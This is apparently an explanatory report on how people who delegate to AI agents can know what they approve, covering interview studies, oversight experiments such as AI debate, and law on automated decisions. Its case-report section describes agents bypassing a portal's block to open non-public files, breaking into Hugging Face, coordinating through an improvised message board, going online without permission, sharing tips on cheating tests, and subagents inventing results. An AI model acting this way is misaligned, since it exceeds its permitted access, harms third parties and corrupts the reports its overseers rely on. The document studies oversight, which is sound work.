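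The newsletter Latent Space reports from the same study that about 73 per cent of the agents' actions appeared to have a person in the loop and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A person in the loop can intervene but may not know when to. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring for code, because a developer can restore an earlier version. It would be less reassuring in a supplier search, where the finance chief would not know which omissions to reverse.

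Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. How much control this leaves with the user depends largely on which decisions fall into each category. Asking an agent to find a reliable packaging supplier is a decision about what to do, but turning "reliable" into a rule that removes 197 firms would probably count as a decision about how to do it.

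The study also found that the more expertise people had in the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Experts may give clearer instructions, or they may feel able to check more work at once. Either way, heavy delegation does not by itself show that the principal is uninformed.

### When the recommendation becomes the starting point

Records of clicks and approvals do not show why people accept a recommendation. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, took place at work and included a demonstration of the system.

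A recruiting director said that in his organisation "the AI recommendation becomes the starting point." Colleagues usually followed it unless someone had a very strong reason not to, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the team. He said choosing something else felt like "the decision that needs defending". This is close to the personal penalty for departing from advice in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. A high approval rate in his team could therefore come from good recommendations, ignorance, or people who knew better and kept quiet.

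The six doctors, by contrast, expected to evaluate the system's suggestions and override them where necessary, so they needed no special justification for rejecting one. A radiologist wanted the software to flag when a poor scan might have limited its performance, so that he could consider this alongside his own reading. Even if his hospital's approval rate matched the recruiting director's, it might mean something quite different.

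An automated system approved or refused loans, and bank employees had to explain the result to customers. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters. In these cases, their experience suggested that the system had missed something important, but they had little scope to add the information or change the outcome. Unlike the finance chief, these managers had lost formal authority as well as real authority.

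The scheduling cases add another reason to distrust a count of overrides. At one restaurant chain, staff followed the system for a while after each inspection and then went back to their previous arrangement, mainly because they disliked the system's.

The study can show that these situations occur, but not how often. The remark about the starting point came from one director, although Lee and colleagues place a marketing manager's workplace in the same category. They also recruited participants by domain, so doctors may have kept more control because of professional norms rather than the design of their software. Many of the systems were narrower than today's agents, and some may have used fixed rules. An agent that writes persuasive reasons for its choice could make disagreement harder to defend, or easier if those reasons give colleagues something specific to dispute.

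### Skills that people lose or never gain

If people who rely on AI become worse at the underlying work, f, the share of bad proposals they accept, can increase while their approval rate stays high. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average.

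These experiments show that people may fail to acquire a skill, not that they lose one they already have. They are more relevant to Catalini and colleagues' worry about the next generation of experts than to a finance chief with twenty years' experience. To show loss, researchers would need to measure how well experienced people work without AI, both before they adopt it and some time afterwards, and compare them with similar people who never adopted it. They would also have to rule out other changes, such as a heavier workload or harder cases.

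In an internal Anthropic study, some employees worried about losing technical competence or becoming less able to supervise Claude's output, while others welcomed the chance to think at a higher level. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These remarks show what some well-placed people believe about their own work, but they don't measure what those people could still do without AI.

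Anthropic's employees also reported succeeding at tasks outside their usual expertise. A person can therefore understand a smaller share of what she approves even if she has forgotten nothing. If the finance chief understands 30 of her 40 purchases, and AI allows her to take on 40 more in a field she has never worked in and understands none of them, her share falls from 75 to about 38 per cent. The company may still gain from the extra work, but it should not rely heavily on her record on packaging to judge her approvals of, say, laboratory equipment.

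### Data that would separate the explanations

A company could learn whether its approvals mean anything by collecting a few further figures.

| Measure | Good agent, informed principal | Uninformed principal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | High | High |
| Planted errors that she approves | Few | Many |
| Rejections for reasons not in the agent's summary | Some, whenever the agent errs | Almost none |
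| Time spent | Longer when there are warning signs | Much the same for every case |

Planted errors are the most direct test, because they measure f. A colleague could slip ten bad recommendations into the finance chief's queue over a year and, before any order went out, withdraw the ones she approved. If she caught none of the ten, her rate of catching such errors would probably be below about 26 per cent, since someone with a higher rate would miss all ten less than one time in twenty. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. A summary that left out a well-known supplier would test whether she knows the market, which a misspelt company name would not, since she could spot that just by reading carefully.

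Her rejections are informative only if she records a reason that did not come from the agent's summary, such as "their warehouse flooded last spring". But she will rarely have reason to reject a good agent's recommendations. If 1 per cent of them were bad, she would see a bad one about every two and a half years, so the company would learn very little by waiting for it.

Review time is easy to record but also easy to misread. The 20 per cent delay that He and colleagues found for AI-written pull requests is elapsed time, which includes hours when the reviewer was doing something else. Even average active reading time is not very informative, because a reviewer could spend five minutes on every file and still not know what to look for. It is more useful to see whether she slows down when something is wrong, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when they had a less accurate AI.

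The company could also ask her to make a few decisions each year before she sees the recommendation. Over several years, this would show whether her own judgement was getting worse. With planted errors alone, the company could not tell worsening judgement from growing haste. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar check for AI research, in which auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it would take 90 audits. No AI company has yet tried the procedure, so nobody knows how reliably auditors could tell whether people understand the work or have just memorised the documentation.

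## Case reports of how errors by AI agents came to light

A case report, unlike most workplace records, starts from a known mistake, so it can show who found the mistake, what they knew and how long it took them to find it. In most of the cases below, the principal was an AI company or a research team that kept detailed records of what its agents did. A finance chief who relies on an agent would usually have much less information about what it did.

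### The Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to find information about public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the block and opened non-public files. These contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

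| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
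| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI was the principal here, and the agent's access was a hidden action. Checking the agent's answer would probably not have exposed it, because a correct spending figure looks the same whether the agent got it from a public page or a blocked one.

The evidence was in OpenAI's own records for up to 54 days before anyone there noticed it. OpenAI found it only after its agents attacked another company in July, which prompted a review of billions of earlier test and training runs. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A principal can therefore have a complete record of an agent's actions without knowing what the agent did.

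Services Australia ran the portal and might have noticed the access on its own. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI had known about the incident for 29 days when that email informed the Australian government. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from the company that chose to wait. It could do so because companies were free to decide whether to report such incidents, which Australia now plans to change.

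The government's first public account was also too reassuring. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other public bodies appeared to have been "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of the three was the health institute whose non-public data the agent had tried to get. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public. In November the government published its review's recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

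OpenAI has since become faster at notifying those affected by breaches. Kwon said that it now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. The monitoring may be only part of the reason, because OpenAI had also decided to notify people before it fully understood what had happened.

### A warning before the Hugging Face attack

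The July attack that led to this review was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had received a warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent use the message board and other instances of agents going online without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

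Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of its own AI and, according to Scientific American, announced it before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' messages or instructions, but it could see what was happening on its own systems.

The decision on 27 June may have looked better at the time than it does in hindsight. Suppose that stopping a test costs $50,000 and that one in 200 such alerts precedes an incident that does $5 million of damage. The expected damage from carrying on is then $25,000, so carrying on would be the right choice. If it were one in 50, the expected damage would be $100,000 and the staff should have stopped. Judging their decision would require knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless.

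OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events from 7 to 13 July. That period included many of the key events but not the earlier warnings, so the outside review did not settle whether OpenAI should have acted in June, even if every finding is accurate.

### Research proposals judged by people who knew the subject

OpenAI's staff had information that they did not read or did not act on. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied principals who knew a great deal about the work they had delegated. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper asked whether a language model's "personality" could be divided into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The other set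 out to design an alarm that would go off when a change in tables of data made a model's predictions from them less accurate.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further credits for experiments. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems in their computing setup, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

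The original researchers then graded the resulting papers as if for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agent working on the alarm had tried six approaches and given up on all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. He also pointed out that the agent's method had beaten two existing ones only on artificially altered data. The paper did not compare the three methods on data that had changed naturally. On that data, the score of the agent's method fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

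Ratification worked here, since the principals rejected weak proposals for specific reasons of their own. It is less clear how much this depended on their special knowledge. The agents could also ask another AI agent to review their drafts. This reviewer saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the same objections as the principals. However, it usually called the papers weak rejects and listed their most serious faults next to minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. One outside AI tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. The principals' knowledge seems to have mattered most for deciding which faults were fatal.

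The test included no good papers, so Kirgis and colleagues caution that the AI reviewers may reject everything. The same is true of the human reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Their detailed criticisms make blanket rejection unlikely, but a stricter test would have included a good paper by other people and hidden who wrote each one. The team also discloses, as a possible source of bias, that some core members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

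This review also took experts days, which is why the study covers only two papers, and the experts had already spent months on the same questions. A finance chief who had put that much work into finding a supplier would not need an agent. She could still use the method occasionally by giving the agent a purchase her staff had just researched by hand and comparing the two shortlists.

### Agents that misreport their own work

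The agents in this study also passed some tasks to other agents, called subagents, which put the main agent in the principal's position for those tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found five instances in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results in its report to the main agent. They had told the main agent to double-check the subagents' work, and it caught all five false reports before they could reach the final paper.

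This is better than Catalini and colleagues' concern about shared blind spots would suggest. The main agent only had to compare the subagent's report with something the subagent had not written, such as the output of the experiment, to catch a false result. It did not need to understand the subject better than the subagent did. Likewise, a second agent could probably catch an invented delivery time by checking the supplier's price list.

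The main agents caught all five false reports, but they had more trouble judging the quality of the research. They kept working on papers after their own AI reviewer had pointed out central faults in them. So if the finance chief used a second agent to check the first, she might get reliable facts about the three suppliers even though they were poorly chosen.

The researchers found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. If anything, the agents dropped ambitious claims too readily. They also disclosed in their reports that their own reviewer had rejected the work. The researchers could therefore take the reported results largely at face value and concentrate on what those results proved. A principal whose agent invents results has to check the facts first, which leaves her less time to consider whether the agent asked the right question.

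### Who held independent knowledge

The person who spots an error may have no part in the decision. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a report, prepared partly with a language model, and an outside academic noticed that it contained faulty references. A specialist may wonder why she has never heard of a cited work that does not exist, while an official without a background in the field would see nothing unusual about the reference. This kind of check takes no work from the principal, but it depends on outsiders being able to read the document, and a company would normally keep something like a summary of three packaging suppliers internal.

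The table compares the other four cases.

| Case | Principal | Who found the problem | What they could draw on | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI | Stored records of the agent's run | Up to 54 days later |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Activity on its own systems | Before OpenAI knew |
| Research papers | The original authors | The original authors | Months of work on the same question | When they reviewed the papers |
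| False reports by subagents | The main agent | The main agent | Probably the experiments' output | Within the six-day run |

In each case, whoever found the problem had a source of information other than the agent's own account. The finance chief has no such source when she reads only the summary. But the pattern is partly a selection effect, because an error that nobody could have detected independently would never have become a case. These examples therefore suggest that people need an independent source to find an error, but they don't show how often people have one.

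The case reports also do not show how common such errors are. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, but this figure does not count individual errors and covers only what OpenAI's review has found. Anthropic told the October hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. This is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have recognised such access.

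Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many errors remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first team has found two thirds of the second team's errors, so if it has also found two thirds of all errors, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for both teams to see. It also requires two searches, and in the Medicare case only OpenAI's found anything.

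An incident can become public without the public learning how long it took to discover. In one case, OpenAI's agents turned a wiki into a message board for sharing tips on cheating in tests. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's public statement did not say what the company had known or when it had found out.

The errors that most concern the finance chief are probably among the least likely to appear in case reports. Hugging Face had reason to investigate because the agents had broken into its systems, but a good supplier that an agent leaves off a shortlist wouldn't know to complain, because it never learns that anyone considered it.

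## Tests of ways to inform the principal

In the case reports, the people who found the errors all had an independent source of information, and a principal can try to arrange one in advance. She might ask a second agent to argue against the first, read some of the evidence herself, or look at what the first agent rejected. Vendors can also train agents to serve her better, and her company can limit what an agent may do until its record justifies giving it more freedom. The evidence for these remedies ranges from experiments with hundreds of people to simple arithmetic.

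### Two advisers with opposite causes

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for using two partisan investigators instead of one impartial one. Suppose the finance chief buys equally from two suppliers and could move business to A, move it to B, or leave the split alone. A single investigator looks into both firms and earns a bonus if his findings lead to a change. Once he has a good argument for A, he has reason to stop, because an equally good argument for B would leave the split unchanged and cost him the bonus. Two investigators would both keep looking if one earned a bonus when A gained business and the other when B did.

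Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that in this theory the decision-maker can commit to payments that depend on the outcome. With AI agents, a vendor could instead reward winning arguments during training, and a user can instruct two agents to argue opposite sides.

Adding advisers does not always give a decision-maker more information. Kamenica cites Shin's 1998 result that a decision-maker learns more from two opposed advisers with independent, verifiable evidence than from seeing a single piece of such evidence herself. But when disclosure is costly, each adviser may disclose less because the other is disclosing too. The decision-maker can then be worse off with an extra adviser, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*.

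### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a similar arrangement for supervising AI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The finance chief with her one-page summary is in the position of a judge in consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position.

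Early experiments asked judges about stories that only the advisers could read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate helped when the advisers were people but not when they were AI systems, which quoted much less useful evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger models and a tool that marked genuine quotations, and found a clear benefit from debate.

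Two later experiments used factual claims instead of stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific topics, with 507 people across five versions of the experiment. The table shows how often human judges chose the correct answer from two options.

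| Experiment | Without AI help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human advisers (2023) | – | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, AI advisers (2023) | – | 80% | 78% |
| Stories, AI advisers (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Little-known science (2026) | 41% | 49% | 58% |

For the last two rows, the first column gives the debate group's answers before the debate. The 2026 result is weaker than it looks because the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its rise may be a return towards the average. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between the debate and single-adviser groups could easily be due to chance.

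Debate helps most when the advisers know something the judge does not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a single adviser and with a judge answering alone, on nine tasks with AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task. It clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the advisers had a text that the judge could not see. On mathematics, coding and logic, its advantage over the judge alone was small or absent. The finance chief's situation is like the one where debate clearly helped, since the agents have read the suppliers' files and she has not.

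### Whether one adviser is a fair comparison

In most of these experiments, the researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes it a weak rival to debate. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in 84 per cent of the sessions in which it was right and 63 per cent of those in which it was wrong. At those rates, judges with an adviser that was right 85 per cent of the time would choose correctly in about 77 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent after a debate. Debate would do better only if the adviser was right less than about 70 per cent of the time. These estimates are rough because people would probably trust a better adviser more, including when it was wrong.

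Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The judge was then as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. When a second system argued against the adviser's choice, the judge was slightly less accurate when the adviser was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. Debate therefore mainly protects against bad advice, and it is more useful when the agent is often wrong or mistakes have serious consequences.

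*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The stronger model proposed its own solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by between 7 and 10 percentage points in three of the five combinations of models. It made no measurable difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it.

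A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. So the finance chief may need only one good objection to the recommended supplier, provided she checks it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and all the judges were AI models. Extra rounds may still help in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), another rebuttal partly made up for a weak judge.

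A company could also have an AI model judge the debate, but in Carro and colleagues' experiments the results varied widely between models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open-weight model, from 72 to 48 per cent. With human judges, combining several people's votes worked best, and having them discuss the question afterwards did not improve the results.

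Each debate session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes. At that rate, debating each of the finance chief's 40 purchases once would take just over seven hours a year, but debating all 30 claims in a single summary would take five and a half hours. Debate may become more useful as AI systems become more persuasive. When Khan and colleagues made their advisers more persuasive, judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after hearing from only one adviser.

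All of these judges were shown the right answer, either as one of two answers or as a solution to accept or reject. A debate between two of the three shortlisted suppliers could improve the choice between them, but a better firm could still be among the 197 that the agent left out.

### Advisers that share a blind spot

A second agent would help catch the first agent's omissions if it overlooked different firms. But two agents that learned from similar text and search the same directory may both miss a firm with a poor website, or both interpret "reliable" in a way that excludes it. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, the two debaters were normally copies of the same model. Copies instructed to disagree defend opposite conclusions but still have the same knowledge.

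Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models sharing more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar errors. Buying a second agent from another vendor may therefore help less than expected.

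For the same reason, a vote among many models can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not be used to identify which one.

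A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues is closer to the supplier search. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of them were probably unsuitable for the job, so this is not a measure of error. But it shows that a candidate whom one model rejects has a much worse chance with the next than if the rankings were independent.

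If two agents each missed the best supplier in 20 per cent of searches, and the second missed it in 60 per cent of the searches where the first did, both would miss it in 12 per cent of searches. That is three times as often as if their omissions were independent. The finance chief could probably reduce the overlap by giving the second agent a different directory, and she should not show it the first agent's shortlist before it searches.

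### Reading the sources

The most direct alternative to hearing more from agents is for the principal to read what the agents read. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges were right 92.5 per cent of the time when they had the story and 75.6 per cent after a debate. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate also did no better than giving the judge the text.

For people, the advantage of reading is less clear. Khan and colleagues did not test human judges with the full story, but they cite an earlier study in which readers answered 89 per cent of similar questions correctly. Their own judges reached 88 per cent after debates of at most 900 words, whereas a typical story was about 5,000. Khan and colleagues regard 89 per cent as a minimum for people who can read the text, because they had chosen questions that careful readers answered correctly. Even so, debate gave people most of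 what they needed in about a fifth of the reading.

The finance chief does not have to read everything. If three of the thirty claims in a summary were unsupported by their sources, checking five at random would find at least one of them about 43 per cent of the time. She would do better to start with the claims that would change her decision if they were false. But she can use the sources the agent selected only to check what it wrote about the firms it selected.

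### Sampling what the agent rejected

To learn about the other 197 suppliers, she could ask for the full list and check some of them herself. Suppose the agent wrongly excluded 20 firms that met her needs. If she picks 10 of the 197 at random, the chance that she picks at least one of the 20 is

1 − (177/197 × 176/196 × … × 168/188) ≈ 67 per cent.

Checking 10 firms at 15 minutes each takes two and a half hours. Checking 20 would take five hours and raise the chance of finding one that was wrongly dropped to about 90 per cent. A single find could reveal a faulty rule, such as one that dropped every firm without a published price list, and the principal could then ask the agent to search again without that rule.

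Sampling is much better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If the agent wrongly excluded only one firm, the best one, a sample of 10 would include it about 5 per cent of the time. A sample with no mistakes is also weak reassurance, because even with 50 wrongful exclusions, she would find none in a sample of 10 about 5 per cent of the time.

Sampling may therefore be more useful for testing the agent than for rescuing a particular purchase. Checking two rejected suppliers from each of her 40 purchases would take 20 hours a year and give her 80 results. If 10 per cent of the agent's rejections were wrong, she would expect to find about eight errors, enough for a rough estimate of its error rate.

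The manager has to draw the sample of rejected firms herself, because an agent that chose it could pick firms that were easy to reject. She also has to recognise a good supplier. If she did so only half the time, a sample of 10 would reveal at least one of the 20 wrongful exclusions in about 41 per cent of searches, rather than 67 per cent. No sample of rejected firms will include a supplier that the search never found. These percentages are calculated from the assumptions, and a trial would be needed to show whether busy managers keep up the checks.

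### Her own judgement, and planted errors

If the principal writes down her own view before she sees the agent's, she can tell afterwards whether the advice changed her mind. Rahman and colleagues asked all their judges to do this. When the judge was initially right and the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge switched to the wrong answer in 71 of 140 sessions (51%). When the judge was initially wrong and the adviser was right, the judge switched to the right answer in 62 of 83 (75%). Because every judge recorded a view, we can't tell from the experiment whether doing so helped. Carro and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation.

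The finance chief cannot judge 200 unknown firms in advance, but she can spend ten minutes writing down her criteria and a few suppliers she expects to see. If one of those suppliers is missing from the shortlist, she can ask why. The method depends on her knowledge of the market, so it will become less useful if that knowledge goes out of date.

The consultancy experiments amount to large trials of planted errors, because the researchers decided when the adviser would be wrong. Rahman and colleagues' judges ended up accepting 63 per cent of the wrong advice, and a company would want to know the same figure for its own staff. The figure may be different at work, where far fewer than half of the recommendations should be wrong and people may be less alert. The test also gives the principal no more information about the recommendation in front of her, although her company could use the result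 to decide which purchases need a second reviewer.

### Training an agent to be loyal

Another approach is to change the agent itself. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a loyal agent as one that does not reveal private facts an outside party could use against its principal, and does not let that party's misleading claims change its decisions. For example, if a supplier's sales system asks how much the finance chief could pay, the agent should continue negotiating without naming her limit.

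They trained three small open-weight models on invented cases of bargaining, financial advice and similar tasks. For the tests of secrecy, another AI model read each reply and tried to work out the principal's private facts. The reward was

R = U − 0.5L,

where U is progress on the task, from 0 to 1, and L is the share of private information that the other model recovered, weighted by how harmful it would be. Suppose the finance chief's price limit has a weight of 3, her deadline 2 and her quarrel with the current supplier 1. A reply that fully serves her purpose but gives away the deadline has L = 2/6 and earns about 0.83. If it also gives away the price limit, it earns about 0.58.

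In the manipulation tests, the agent read material that included misleading claims, then chose among fixed options. It earned the most when it made the choice that the honest evidence supported and gave reasons based on that evidence.

| Model | Private information leaked | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 37%, then 6% after training | 59%, then 71% |
| Marin (8B) | 57%, then 13% | 52%, then 80% |
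| Qwen3 (4B) | 58%, then 19% | 54%, then 66% |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 19% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extra training | 11% | 88% |

The trained models also made more progress on their tasks, so they did not protect secrets simply by refusing to talk. But Qwen3 made correct decisions more often with a prompt about loyalty (73 per cent) than after the training. AI models did most of the grading, although their scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of 120 cases.

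This training protects the principal from outsiders, which is different from informing her. The tests checked each reason the agent gave against the evidence, but not whether the agent had left out a reason against its choice or whether a better option existed. An agent could improve its score by giving fewer reasons, and Huang and colleagues found that the trained models did write fewer. A loyal agent might therefore guard the finance chief's price limit well and still give her a shorter summary with the same three suppliers.

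### Rules that adjust an agent's authority

Several 2026 proposals would adjust an agent's authority to the task and the agent's record. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, recommend stricter control when a task is hard to verify or its effects are hard to undo. In the supplier case, the agent could draw up shortlists freely, because the finance chief can always ask for another, but a three-year contract would need closer checks. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to question ambiguous requests instead of carrying out anything that no rule forbids.

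Dixon's rule weights an AI's recommendation mainly by outside validation and treats the AI's reported confidence separately, which guards against an agent that is equally sure of its good and bad advice. Tian distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do, and shows mathematically why a principal might extend permissions in stages. In Tian's model, better monitoring gives the principal more options, but revealing everything it finds is not always best, because the way the principal uses the information changes the agent's incentives. This complication applies only to agents that respond to incentives. Tian also cites research on how fragile the monitoring of AI systems can be, which is a reason not to rely only on reading a model's written reasoning.

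These rules depend on performance information that they do not produce. Suppose the finance chief's company will let the agent sign small contracts once the company is 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the agent's recommendations are bad. It would need 59 randomly chosen recommendations in a row to pass a full independent check, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 per cent. The finance chief's past approvals would not count as checks. At 40 purchases a year, reaching 59 takes about a year and a half, and a new version of the model could make the record out of date.

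### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how well experiments support them, starting with the strongest.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sources | Matched or beat debate in the comparisons with AI judges | Reading time, and sources that the agent selected |
| Debate | Several experiments with people | Comparison with advisers that were wrong half the time |
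| One independent critique | Three of five combinations of AI models | No human judges |
| Training for loyalty | Large gains on invented cases | Protects the principal without informing her |
| Planted errors | Experiments with deliberately wrong advice | Measures her checking, not the current recommendation |
| Recording a judgement first | Experiments in which everyone did so | No comparison group |
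| Adjusting authority | Simulations and theory | Needs verified results |
| Sampling rejected options | Arithmetic | Rarely finds a single lost supplier |

The order would be different if the aim were to find a supplier that the agent had left out. Sampling would come first, followed by writing down expected names. The experiments on debate and sources would offer little guidance, because the researchers supplied the options.

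## What the law requires of the person who decides

The remedies in the last section are optional, but the law requires a person to be involved in some decisions. The question is then how much that person must know for her involvement to count. Most of these laws protect the people a company decides about, such as loan applicants and employees. A finance chief who gets poor advice about packaging must instead rely mainly on agency law and her company's contract with the vendor.

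### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

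In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

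The Court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. SCHUFA therefore had something close to real authority over the loan, even though the bank had formal authority.

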